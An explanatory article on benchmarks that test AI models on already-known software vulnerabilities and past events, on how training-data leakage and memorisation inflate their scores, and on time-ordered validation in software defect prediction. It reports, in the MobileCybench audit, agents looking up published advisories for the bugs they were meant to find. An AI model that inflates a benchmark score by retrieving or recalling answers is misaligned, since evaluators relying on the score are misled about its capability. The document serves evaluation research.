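# Retrospective benchmarks of AI capability and the problem of training-data leakage

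## What a retrospective benchmark is and how answers leak into it

A retrospective benchmark tests an AI model on cases whose answers the test's authors already knew. The cases may be software bugs that programmers have found and fixed, or events that have already happened, and the model has to find the bug or forecast the event as if it were still unknown. Researchers call this retrodiction or backtesting, and they use the score to estimate how well the model would find undiscovered bugs or forecast future events.

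The estimate goes wrong when the model already has the answer. Leakage is any route by which the model gets information about the answer that a fair test would withhold. Many authors call it "contamination" when the route is the training data. Inflation is the part of a score that is due to leakage rather than skill. Software engineers had the same problem earlier when they tried to predict which parts of a program would prove faulty. They learned to split their data by time, training each predictor only on cases older than those in the test.

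### A bug and an election

An evaluator can make a test case from a software fault that has already been fixed. For example, a program that opens image files might fail to check the length of one field, so that a malformed image crashes it. Someone reports the fault, and the maintainers publish a patch, a change to the code that removes it. The evaluator then gives a model the source code from before the patch and asks it to find the fault. A fault that an attacker could exploit is a vulnerability, and a disclosed vulnerability often has a CVE, a public identifier for that flaw. *HoF-Bench* (2026) contains 95 CVEs from eight code repositories, all of which an AI analyser had already discovered. It tests whether another analyser can find them again from the vulnerable source code.

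In the forecasting case, an evaluator working today picks a past date, say 1 March 2024, and asks a model how likely a given candidate is to win the election that November. The evaluator knows who won, but the model should use only what people knew on the chosen date, called the as-of date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) makes this rule exact. It defines τ(c), for any claim c in the model's reasoning, as the earliest time at which the public could have known or derived c. The claim leaks if τ(c) is later than the as-of date. A forecast as of 1 March may therefore use February's polls but not October's. The bug's as-of date is the last day before anyone mentioned it in public, so the model should not use the report, the patch or any later commentary.

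A model's training cutoff is the date when, according to its developer, its training data end. It is the same for every case the model is tested on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a cutoff of June 2026. A model with that cutoff that must answer as if it were March 2024 has already been trained on more than two years of later text.

### Why evaluators use old cases

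The alternative is a prospective test, whose answers do not exist, or are known to nobody, when the model responds. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard for forecasting. The evaluator asks about open questions, waits for them to resolve, and then scores the model's answers. The wait can last months or years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. A backtest gives a result at once and lets an evaluator compare each new release with the last on the same questions. Backtests are even more convenient for software, because a documented bug comes with a patched version of the program, and an evaluator can use the two versions to grade the answer automatically.

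*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the best-known benchmark of this type in security, contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. All come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and records the crashes. In the main task, an agent, meaning a model that can run commands and use tools, receives the unpatched code and a short description of the vulnerability (median length 24 words). To succeed, it must write an input that triggers the flaw, crashing the unpatched program but not the patched one. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce one known vulnerability from a public report. One run through the whole benchmark cost Wang and colleagues roughly $3,000.

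The best result in their paper was 22.0%, by GPT-5 on a subset of 300 cases. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 78.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the full set, and Neowin reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber (*OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*). Such scores are high partly for reasons unrelated to leakage. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) examined a run in which GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tasks. The rate fell to 78.8% when only inputs that triggered the intended bug were counted.

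These numbers inform judgements about how dangerous a model is. Developers publish a system card describing the safety tests for each major model, and CyberGym scores have appeared in the cards for Claude, Kimi and GLM. Anthropic sorts its models into tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model can give meaningful help with known attack techniques, while a Tier 2 model can carry out whole operations by itself and develop new means of attack. The tier affects which safeguards the company must build before a broad release. OpenAI, after its own capability tests, put all three of its GPT-5.6 models in the "High" category for cybersecurity. Governments want such measurements too. According to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most capable models.

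A leak in a test of this kind makes a model look more dangerous than it is. That errs on the side of caution when deciding whether to release the model, but defenders who use the same score to judge how well it can help find their own bugs will expect too much. By September 2026 Anthropic had dropped CyberGym from its system cards because scores had come too close to the ceiling. It now reports ExploitGym, in which the agent must turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. ExploitGym consists of 869 past vulnerabilities, so leakage could affect it too.

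### Three routes

An answer can reach the model through its weights, through the tools and files it can access during the test, or through the hindsight of the people who wrote the task.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts to fit a vast body of text. That text includes public code, bug reports and news, so the weights may retain a patch, a description of the bug or the result of an election. *RealVuln* (2026), a test of vulnerability scanners on 26 public repositories, says that some or all of those repositories were probably in the training data, and warns that memorised vulnerabilities could raise recall, the share of known bugs that a scanner finds. As a partial defence, the benchmark includes 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that a careless scanner would flag. Remembering that a file contains some vulnerability does not help a model avoid the traps in that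 file, though remembering the exact faulty line would.

Answers can leak during the test even if the model has not memorised them. An agent with web access can look up the published advisory for the bug it is supposed to discover. The audit in *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in mobile apps, found such lookups in four of 124 successful runs, all on one app whose vulnerability had been public since 2023. Choosing cases newer than the training cutoff does not prevent this, because a search engine can return a fix published yesterday. *MobileCybench* therefore considers the date of public disclosure as well as the cutoff when judging what a run could have drawn on. Its audit checked only for lookups, and the paper states that memorisation remains possible.

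Zhang and colleagues measured memory and lookup separately in forecasting. They broke each model's written reasoning into single claims and estimated how far each claim moved the forecast using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They defined leakage as the share of that influence that came from claims the public could not have known on the as-of date. They applied this measure to 1,942 questions that had resolved before the training cutoffs of all three models, and to 827 that resolved after them, where the weights cannot contain the outcome.

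| Model | Older questions, no search | Newer questions, no search | Newer questions, date-filtered search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2% | 0.6% | 16.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.7% | 0.5% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 18.5% |

The small remainder in the middle column comes from invented claims that happened to carry late dates. In the right-hand column, about a sixth of the reasoning that mattered came from pages with wrong dates or later edits, which got through even though the search tool was supposed to return only pages from before the as-of date. The measure examines only what the model writes down, so it would miss leakage in a model that had learned the outcome in training but argued for it from older facts.

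Choosing or wording a case in hindsight can give away its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a backtest run in 2025 that includes a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a "yes" could not yet have been scored in 2025. A forecaster that can tell when the test takes place can therefore deduce "no" without knowing anything about her health.

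In benchmarks built from known software bugs, hindsight usually enters through the bug's description. Wang and colleagues built CyberGym with four levels of information and tested GPT-4.1 at each. The agent reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities from the code alone and 9.4% when it also had the description. Adding a trace of the original crash raised the figure to 13.1%, and adding the patch and the patched code raised it to 17.1%. Whether the description counts as leakage depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A defender who has just read a vulnerability report also has a description, so 9.4% is a fair measure of reproducing reported flaws, but not of discovering unknown ones. Someone who knew the fix wrote the description, and a cutoff date doesn't remove that hindsight.

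### Skill, recency and memorised answers

Skill is the ability to work out an answer from material that a fair test allows. A memorised answer raises the score without any such work. A third factor, recency, is a model's legitimately better knowledge of times near its training cutoff. A model whose data end in June 2026 has been trained on a lot of text about that spring's politicians, prices and software libraries, and none about those of the following year. It will probably forecast July 2026 better than July 2027 even if no answers have leaked. Recency is real ability, though it fades as the model ages. Because recency and memorised answers both make scores fall after the cutoff, comparing older with newer cases is not enough by itself to distinguish them.

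An invented example shows how memorised answers can raise a benchmark score. A benchmark has 100 documented bugs, 60 made public before the model's training cutoff and 40 after it. Without memorised answers, the model would solve 30% of the bugs in each group. But it has memorised the answers to 15 of the 60 older bugs and solves those every time.

| Cases | Number | Solved on average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
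| Older, memorised | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| Older, not memorised | 45 | 13.5 | 30% |
| All older | 60 | 28.5 | 47.5% |
| Newer | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Whole benchmark | 100 | 40.5 | 40.5% |

Inflation is 17.5 percentage points on the older cases and 10.5 on the whole. It is smaller than the 15 memorised bugs might suggest, because the model would have solved 4.5 of those on skill. In general, with skill s, a share f of cases older than the cutoff and a share m of those memorised, the score is

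s + f × m × (1 − s).

The formula assumes that memorised bugs are of average difficulty. If the model has mostly memorised famous, easy bugs that it would have solved anyway, the formula overestimates the inflation.

Now suppose the developer releases a successor with the same skill but a later cutoff, so that all 100 bugs are old, and that it has also memorised a quarter of them. It scores 47.5%, seven points more than its predecessor, although its skill has not improved. Memorisation adds less to the score when skill is high. At a skill of 80%, it would add only three points on the original mixture of cases, because the model would solve most of the memorised bugs anyway.

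### When leakage is small

The quarter in the example is an assumption, and for real benchmarks the figure has to be measured. Several measurements have found that leakage has little effect. *CheckerBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write static-analysis checkers, programs that scan code for a given flaw without running it. On 100 of its tasks, the paper replaced telling names in the text with neutral ones of the same meaning. The rate at which models recalled the exact CVE fell from 10% to 1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 8% to 1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but their success rates on the task itself fell by only three and two percentage points. The models plainly remembered some of the CVEs, but this hardly helped them, and on 100 tasks drops that small could also be due to chance.

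The forecasting experiment supports the same conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues added a step that checked every claim and removed the late ones, the leaked share of reasoning for Qwen3.5-35B with search fell from 13.1% to 1.8% on the older questions. Its accuracy, which they define as one minus the squared difference between forecast and outcome, fell by 1.5 points, and the other two models' accuracy fell by less than half a point.

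For CyberGym, Wang and colleagues compared each model's success on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its cutoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the older vulnerabilities and 12.5% of the newer ones, and GPT-5 and o4-mini also did very slightly better on the newer ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but GPT-4.1 had only eight successes in 142 attempts on the newer group, too few to rule out a real drop of about two fifths. Equal scores would not prove that nothing leaked either, because easier newer cases can hide a leak in the older ones. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review, describes a study in which performance was sometimes higher after the cutoff, and attributes this to differences between the older and newer records.

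Such a finding also holds only for the models compared. CyberGym's newest vulnerability dates from April 2025, and the training data of Claude Fable 5.1 run to June 2026, so the benchmark has no cases newer than that model's training data to compare with the older ones.

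## Splitting data by time in defect prediction

Defect prediction estimates which parts of a program contain bugs before anyone has found them, so that developers can review or test those parts first. Researchers usually train a small statistical classifier on part of a project's history and test it on the rest. For a long time, most of them chose the test portion at random. Scores often dropped when researchers split the history by date instead.

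### Learning from past changes

Developers submit their work in commits, batches of edits stored with a date, an author and a message. Tan (2015), in *Online Defect Prediction for Imbalanced Data*, predicted which changes contained bugs, where a change is the edits that one commit makes to one file. The aim was a tool that would warn programmers at the network company Cisco as soon as they submitted faulty code.

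Such a tool needs labelled examples, and the labels come from later repairs. Tan's program searched the history for changes that fixed a bug, recognising them by the word "fix" or a bug report number in the commit message. For every line that a fix deleted or altered, it found the most recent earlier change to that line and labelled that change buggy. It labelled all other changes clean.

The program then turned each change into a list of numbers, called features. These covered the change's size, author and time, how often each word occurred in the code and the message, and how often each kind of syntactic element appeared. A classifier, here a type of decision tree, learned which features tended to go with the buggy label. It could then flag new changes as likely to be buggy on the day developers made them.

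Precision is the share of flagged changes that are buggy. Recall is again the share of bugs found, here counted in buggy changes. Tan cared most about precision, because developers who keep investigating false alarms soon ignore the tool.

The usual way to estimate both figures is k-fold cross-validation. The evaluator shuffles the labelled changes and splits them into k equal parts, often ten. The evaluator then trains a classifier on all but one part, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been the test set once. The method wastes little data, and it works well when the cases are independent of one another and their order does not matter. In *On the Need of Preserving Order of Data*, Falessi, Huang and colleagues (2018) looked at 51 journal articles on defect prediction from the preceding decade. Thirty-one used k-fold cross-validation, and only six kept the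 data in order of time.

### Ten changes in a row

Tan illustrates the problem with ten changes, C1 to C10, listed in the order developers committed them. C4 fixes a bug that C3 introduced, and C7 fixes one that C5 introduced.

Ten-fold cross-validation tests the classifier on each of the ten changes in turn. To test it on C1, the oldest, the procedure trains it on C2 to C10, which no real tool could have used because they did not exist when a developer committed C1.

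The labels also contain information from after the prediction date. Suppose the task is to predict whether C6 is buggy at the moment it is committed. Cross-validation labels C5 as buggy, but the only evidence that C5 is buggy is the repair in C7, which had not happened yet, so C5 would have counted as clean at the time. Removing C7 to C10 from the training data does not solve this, because C5's label still reflects the repair in C7. The evaluator also has to restore the labels to what people knew at the time. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) sets the same requirement for evaluating programs that detect vulnerabilities, and notes that several datasets record dates but that evaluations often ignore them.

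Later changes help a classifier because software projects change their habits. Cabral and Minku, in *Towards Reliable Online Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction*, describe this as concept drift. If p_t(x, y) is the probability of meeting features x together with label y at time t, drift has occurred when

p_t(x, y) ≠ p_{t+Δ}(x, y)

for some interval Δ. The share of buggy changes may rise, for example, or a kind of edit that used to be harmless may start to cause trouble. Cabral and Minku cite a finding by McIntosh and Kamei that classifiers lose a large part of their predictive performance after a year. A random split hides this loss, because it supplies training examples from the same weeks as the test cases.

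### The drop on seven projects

Tan ran both kinds of test on the Cisco code and on six open-source projects.

| Project | Buggy changes | Precision, cross-validation | Precision, time order | Recall, cross-validation | Recall, time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | under 14% | 55.5% | 18.5% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| Linux | 22.8% | 59.0% | 38.9% | 49.0% | 4.0% |
| PostgreSQL | 27.4% | 65.0% | 57.4% | 58.0% | 30.9% |
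| Xorg | 14.7% | 69.0% | 42.4% | 62.0% | 15.6% |
| Eclipse | 20.5% | 59.0% | 45.1% | 48.0% | 17.2% |
| Lucene | 23.6% | 58.0% | 46.2% | 46.0% | 21.7% |
| Jackrabbit | 37.4% | 72.0% | 59.9% | 72.0% | 41.7% |

Precision was 55.5–72.0% under cross-validation and 18.5–59.9% when the data was split by time, an average drop of 18.4 percentage points. At Cisco, more than half of the changes the classifier flagged were defective under cross-validation, but under the time split, which is closer to realistic use, more than four out of five were false alarms. Flagging changes at random would have given a precision of just under 14%, so the classifier was hardly better than chance.

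Leakage probably does not account for the whole drop. For Linux, cross-validation trained each classifier on about 9,400 of 10,443 changes, while the training sets in the time-ordered test averaged 1,608. The difference was similar for the other open-source projects. A classifier with a sixth of the data would probably do worse even without leakage, and Tan did not separate the two effects. The time-ordered figures are still the better guide to what a Cisco programmer would have experienced.

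### Keeping the order

The basic remedy is a temporal split. The evaluator picks a date, trains the classifier on changes made before it, and tests on changes made after it. Tan found that a single split has its own weaknesses. Many bugs in the newest training changes are still undiscovered, so the changes containing them are labeled "clean". In the ten-change example, only one of the five changes before C6 is labeled buggy at that point, although the project's usual rate is two in five. The test period may also be unusual, such as the rush before a release. If it is long, the project may change so much that the training data are out of date by the end.

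Tan dealt with the missing labels by leaving a gap between the training and test periods and using no data from it. During the gap, developers find and fix more of the bugs in the training changes, so the labels improve. Tan suggests making the gap and the test period together about as long as the typical time from a bug's introduction to its repair. A gap of 0.2 years raised precision by an average of 14.4 points for Jackrabbit, and a gap of one year raised it by 15.5 points for PostgreSQL. The drawback is that the classifier can't train on the most recent examples. Bugs can also stay hidden for longer than any practical gap, as the next section describes.

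The other two weaknesses call for several test periods and for retraining between them. This is walk-forward validation, which people who build models of stock prices also use. For a project with five releases it looks like this:

| Run | Train on releases | Test on release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1–3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 5 |

With n releases there are n − 1 runs, and the evaluator averages their scores. A gap of one release would remove one run, since the first classifier, trained on release 1, would be tested on release 3. Tan used time periods instead of releases. The test periods lasted from eight days for Linux to a year for Cisco, with three to ten runs per project. The time-ordered figures in the table of seven projects already come from these runs, with the gap applied.

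The training window can grow with each run, as it does here, or keep a fixed length and drop the oldest data. The evidence conflicts on which is better. McIntosh and Kamei recommended training on a recent window, but an earlier study by Cabral and others found that methods that discard old data did worse than methods that adapt to drift in other ways, possibly because old patterns can come back.

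In its most extreme form, walk-forward validation tests on one commit at a time. In *KG-Commit*, Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues (2026) tested a predictor this way on 78,206 commits from 11 Apache Software Foundation projects. After a warm-up on the first 5% of each project's history, the predictor scored every commit on arrival, using labels only for commits at least 51 places earlier. The researchers refitted its components every 200 commits and chose the threshold for calling a commit risky from past commits alone.

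That last precaution matters because an evaluator who keeps the order can still choose settings by their test scores. Tan tried rebalancing the training data, for example by copying buggy changes or removing clean ones, and precision was 33.3–73.7%, well above the ordinary time-ordered result. But Tan tried many settings and reported the one with the highest precision for each project. A developer could not have known in advance which setting that would be. The 73.7% was for Linux, where recall was 0.9%.

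### How well walk-forward validation predicts the next release

A team predicting bugs in its next release normally chooses the classifier with the best validation score. Falessi and colleagues tested whether keeping the data in time order during validation leads to a better choice. They used nine classifiers to compare walk-forward validation, ten-fold cross-validation repeated ten times, and the bootstrap, which draws training cases at random with replacement and tests on the cases not drawn. The paper lists 15 projects, but its results cover 14, two of them from industry.

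For each project, they set the last release aside. With each technique, they scored all nine classifiers on the earlier releases, trained the best one on all of those releases and measured its performance on the last one. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen defective item above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

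Walk-forward validation led to the best choice in 12 of the 14 projects. Its advantage over the other two techniques was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043 and 0.047), so the evidence that it helps teams choose is modest. The evidence that it gives more accurate estimates is stronger, because its estimated AUC was clearly closer to the AUC on the last release than either alternative's was (p-values far below 0.001).

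Even so, all three techniques overestimated more often than they underestimated, though walk-forward validation overestimated the least. Falessi and colleagues call this surprising. One source of error is that the projects changed so much. In the text editor JEdit, 27.4% of the classes (the building blocks of a Java program) were defective in the first half of its releases and 6.9% in the second half. In Log4J, a logging library, the rate rose from 29.1% to 92.2%. Across the 14 projects, the relative change ranged from −75% to +218% and was statistically significant in 12. Testing on earlier releases cannot account for a shift like that, even when the releases are kept in order. Such shifts should cause errors in both directions, though, so they do not explain why the estimates were more often too high.

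*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) calls time-based validation and testing on a different project more realistic than the alternatives. However, its own check recorded only whether an experiment had tested on unseen data at all.

### Results that depend on the period

A single average can also hide large differences between periods. Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2019), in *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models*, studied classifiers that learn from some projects and predict defects in others. The order of releases matters here too. With releases from 2008, 2009 and 2010, each from a different project, an evaluator can train on one and test on another in six ways. Three of them use a later release to predict defects in an earlier one, which Bangash and colleagues call time-travel.

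They sorted releases of 14 open-source Java projects, dating from November 1999 to February 2009, into half-year periods. They then evaluated five published techniques at each dividing point, with one period left out as a gap. They tried fixed and growing windows for both the training and the test data. Their main measure was the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

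In one configuration, the F-score of a technique called Nam15 fell from above 0.8 at one dividing point to about 0.35 at the next, six months later. An evaluator who tested only one of those periods would have reached a verdict that depended heavily on which one they chose. Nam15 ranked first overall whether or not the evaluation accounted for time, but the other four techniques changed places. Watanabe08 ranked last when the evaluation ignored time but second in two of the four time-ordered configurations.

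Much of the variation in F-scores may come from the defect rate in the test data rather than from the classifiers. A rule that flags every class as defective has perfect recall, and its precision equals the defect rate. That rule gets an F-score of 0.96 on Log4J 1.2, where 92% of classes were defective, and 0.13 on Ivy 1.4, where 7% were. AUC does not depend on the defect rate in this way, and it stayed fairly stable over time in the same experiments. Anyone who compares periods should therefore report the defect rate in each, or use a measure that does not depend on it.

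The study also provides evidence that random splits do not always inflate scores greatly. Averaged over all periods, Bangash and colleagues' time-ordered F-scores were only 0.005 to 0.044 below those from an evaluation that ignored time, and they classed the differences as small to negligible. For one technique, CamargoCruz09, the AUC was higher in time order. In Tan's experiments, by contrast, F had fallen by 26.6 percentage points on average. The results probably differ because Bangash and colleagues never allowed the same project on both sides of the split, whereas Tan trained and tested within one project. If so, a good part of the inflation in Tan's cross-validation came from similarities between changes in the same project, not from using later data as such.

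### Related items on both sides

Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, isolated this effect. The study followed 32.5 million lines of code in 120 TypeScript projects and tried to predict how soon developers would remove each line. A line counted as removed if it disappeared with its whole file or in a commit that deleted more than twenty lines of that file. The study scored its predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of lines that the model orders correctly by lifetime, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

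An early version of the model, which predicted whether a line of code would disappear within ninety days, reached an AUC of 0.92. Gurov doubted this score and looked for a leak. Every feature described the line as it was on the day a developer wrote it, so the features could not have leaked information from the future. Gurov then used the same model and the same lines, all from a single half-year, and changed only the rule for dividing the lines into training and test sets.

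| How the lines were divided | Concordance for removal |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By the commit that added them, or by directory | about 0.75 |
| Forward in time | 0.72 |

The cause was that lines written in the same commit tend to survive or be deleted together. A developer who adds a feature may add two hundred lines to several files in one commit, and if the project later drops the feature, most of those lines are deleted at once. Splitting by file puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data. The model can then use features that identify the commit to predict the same outcome for the test lines as for the training lines. Gurov first suspected shared removals, but keeping all the lines of one removal on the same side of the split lowered concordance only to 0.77. Keeping all the lines of one originating commit together lowered it to about 0.75, close to the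 forward result.

The forward figure of 0.72 for removal is the highest from five test periods. Concordance ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 across them, depending on which projects were deleting code. A researcher who relied on the file split would have expected 0.83 from a model that was barely better than chance in some half-years. Small, local edits to a line were easier to predict, and the leak inflated their concordance less, by about 0.06 compared with 0.11 for removal.

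*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and other applied research, describes the same fault outside software, in recordings of brain activity. Researchers cut a recording into overlapping segments, a random split puts some in the training set and some in the test set, and the model can identify the person instead of the condition.

Sorting by date does not always separate related items. *From Illusion to Insight* (2025) examined tests that train on one version of a program and predict which files are defective in the next. Most files appear in both versions, and many keep their label. The paper therefore tried a rule that ignores the code, giving each old file its previous label and labeling each new file clean. This rule's F1 score (also called the F-score) was 0.74 for Lucene, 0.72 for Groovy and 0.57 for Camel. The paper calls this leakage, although a developer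 would have the old labels, so using them does not violate the time order. The score is easy to misread, though, because a classifier with an F1 of 0.74 on Lucene may have learned only which files were defective last time. Conventional models did well on files whose status stayed the same and poorly on files whose status changed, which developers most need to know about.

### What carries over to language models

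Tan and Gurov could retrain the same classifier under a different split. The evaluator of a language model can change only the test cases, because the developer has already chosen the training data and the evaluator cannot remove anything from it and usually cannot inspect it. The evaluator therefore uses the training cutoff as the dividing date of a temporal split and looks for cases whose answers became public after it, with a margin for uncertain dates.

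In the ten-change example, the evidence against C5 arrived with C7, so the date that mattered was when the code was repaired, not when the faulty code was written. Likewise, a ten-year-old bug can still be a sound test case if its first public trace, the earliest publication of anything that reveals the answer, came after the cutoff. The model will have trained on the faulty code, which any experienced programmer might also have read, but not on anything that reveals the fault.

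Testing on several periods also carries over in part. An evaluator can group cases by the quarter or year of disclosure and report each group's score and number of cases. Full walk-forward validation would require the developer to train a new model for every period, which is far too expensive for large models. The nearest substitute is to test each new release on cases disclosed after its training cutoff. Both the model and the cases then change, so a higher score may reflect a better model or easier bugs.

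Related items are harder to deal with because public code is full of them. For a benchmark like CyberGym, a model's training data may include earlier versions of the same projects, other bugs in them and the fixes for those bugs. Whether this makes a test unfair depends on the claim being tested. *Model validation in machine learning* defines leakage by the time of the prediction, the population it concerns and the intended use. If the claim is that a model can find new bugs in well-known open-source software, knowing that software's history is a fair advantage, since the model will have the same knowledge in use. If the claim is about a company's private code, the test needs projects that were not in the training data. The case is clearer when one patch repaired several bugs. An evaluator can keep those bugs together and date the group by the earliest public trace of any of them, so that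 an old report about one does not give away the others.

Gurov could attribute a difference of 0.11 to the split because the model and the lines stayed the same. Inflation cannot be measured this directly in a finished language model, because the evaluator can only compare older cases with newer ones, and that comparison mixes the effects of the leak, recency and differences in difficulty.

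## Defects that nobody has found yet

A "defective" label rests on evidence, usually a fix, but a "clean" label means only that nobody has found a defect yet. Some defects stay hidden for years, far longer than Tan's gap between the training and test periods. A classifier trained on wrong labels learns false patterns, and an evaluator who tests against them gets a wrong score. The second problem also affects anyone who tests a finished AI model.

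### How a clean label turns out to be wrong

Verification latency is the delay between a code change and the time its true label, defective or clean, becomes known. Song and Minku, in *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance*, cite two measurements of this delay. In ten GitHub projects, Cabral and others found a median of 90 days between a faulty commit and the discovery of its defect. In 20 Apache systems, Chen and others found that typically 33% of the defects introduced in one version were discovered only in later versions. Researchers call a defect dormant if it is discovered several releases after it was introduced.

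*The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta, 2021) illustrates the effect with an imaginary project of three releases and three classes. In the example, a class counts as defective in a release if it contains a defect that developers fix only in a later release.

| Class | History | Release 1, judged after release 2 | Release 1, judged after release 3 | Release 2, judged after release 3 |
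|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | One defect arises and is gone within release 1; another arises in release 2, with a fix in release 3 | Clean | Clean | Defective |
| C2 | One defect arises in release 1, with a fix in release 3 | Clean | Defective | Defective |
| C3 | Two defects arise in release 1, with fixes in releases 2 and 3 | Defective | Defective | Defective |

After release 2, class C2 is labeled clean for release 1 because nobody has fixed its only defect yet. The fix in release 3 shows that this label was wrong. C3 also had a dormant defect in release 1, but it was correctly labeled defective because developers had already fixed another of its defects. Falessi and colleagues call a class like C2, whose defects are all still dormant, "snoring".

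Undiscovered defects leave some defective code labelled clean. A later fix can change that label to defective, but no later discovery can change it back. Labelling programs also make mistakes that waiting does not correct, such as attributing a bug to the wrong commit.

### Dormant defects in 19 Apache projects

To measure the effect of dormant defects, Falessi and colleagues studied 19 Apache projects with more than 4,000 defects and 600 releases in total. They discarded the last half of each project's releases because many defects in those releases might not have been found yet. They trained classifiers on the first two thirds of the remaining releases and tested them on the rest.

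They labelled each training set twice, once using the defects known at the end of the training period and once using those known at the end of the project. The code and the features stayed the same. In the BookKeeper project, for example, the training set covered the first eight releases. The class BookieProtocol.java counted as clean in releases 7 and 8 under the early labels but as defective under the late ones, because of a bug that became visible only after release 11.

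With the early labels, recall fell substantially for all 15 classifiers, while precision did not change significantly. This is probably because each missed defect is labeled as clean code, so the classifier flags fewer classes, but the classes it still flags resemble known defects as closely as before.

The newest release has had the least time to reveal its defects, so Falessi and colleagues removed from the training data every class labelled clean in that release. They kept the classes labelled defective, since a dormant defect cannot make those labels wrong. Recall and the F-score rose by about 30%. Removing the clean classes from one more release sometimes helped further, but going beyond that made the classifiers worse because it left them with fewer and older examples. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (Ahluwalia, Di Penta and Falessi, 2020), an earlier version of the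 study, dropped the whole last release, including the defective classes, and reported gains of about the same size.

### How long to wait before calling a change clean

A team that uses a defect predictor wants to know during the project whether the predictor still works, so it can't wait until the end to label changes. It has to choose a waiting time. A change is labeled "defective" as soon as someone traces a defect to it, and "clean" if the waiting time passes without one. If a defect turns up later, the team has already used a wrong label and can only correct it.

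A short wait for defects to be found leaves many labels wrong. Waiting longer corrects some of them, but the labels then describe the project as it was months ago and may be out of date because of concept drift. McIntosh and Kamei suggested training on changes no more than 90 days old. With a median discovery delay of 90 days, half the defects in those changes would still be undiscovered when the changes became too old to use.

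Song and Minku tried waits of 15, 30, 60 and 90 days on 13 GitHub projects. To obtain labels that were almost certainly true, they removed the most recent changes from each project. The changes they kept had all been in the code for longer than it took to find 99% of the project's known defects. They measured performance by

G-mean = √(share of defective changes flagged × share of clean changes not flagged)

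and then calculated how close the team's estimate would have come to the truth:

validity = 1 − |true G-mean − estimated G-mean|.

Waiting 90 days instead of 15 lowered the proportion of defective changes wrongly labelled clean by 26% at the median and by 71% in one project, wp-Calypso. Surprisingly, these wrong labels hardly affected the estimates, accounting for a median difference in validity of 0.36% and at most about 3%. One reason may be that G-mean measures accuracy separately for defective and clean changes. Undiscovered defects make the defective group smaller and add a few wrong cases to a much larger clean group, which changes neither rate much. Precision would probably suffer more, since every correct warning about an undiscovered defect counts as a false alarm.

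Song and Minku found that stale data mattered more than wrong labels. With both effects counted, validity for the median project was 3.73% lower with a 90-day wait than with a 15-day wait. The choice of wait made a difference of less than 1% in some projects and about 25% in VScode, Microsoft's code editor. Song and Minku recommend 15 days as a default, though not for every project. In Nova, where defects took a median of 97 days to surface and the features examined changed little, the 90-day wait gave the best estimates.

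They also checked whether the wait changed the ranking of models. In seven of the 13 projects, the estimated ranking matched the true one at every wait tested. In the other six, most mismatches involved a single pair of models in the wrong order. The worst was Django at 30 days, with two of three pairs reversed. Song and Minku conclude that comparisons between models are probably reliable whatever the wait.

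Ahluwalia and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. When they evaluated their classifiers on data with dormant defects, the resulting ranking correlated only slightly with the true one and rarely put the best classifier first. The results may differ because the teams ranked different kinds of models. Song and Minku's four models used the same algorithm with different waiting times, so they probably missed similar defects and their scores shifted together. Ahluwalia and colleagues compared different algorithms, which could miss different defects.

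### Predicting vulnerabilities with the labels of the time

The effect was much larger for vulnerabilities, which are rarer than ordinary defects and often stay hidden for years. Jimenez, Rwemalika and colleagues (2019), in *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities*, studied the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the network analyser Wireshark. They criticised earlier work for a "perfect labelling assumption", under which a file counts as vulnerable from the day a developer introduced the flaw, even if nobody found it until years later.

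Jimenez and colleagues compared this setting with one in which the training labels included only vulnerabilities already known at the time. They measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alarms, and TN and FN the numbers of files correctly and wrongly passed as clean, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

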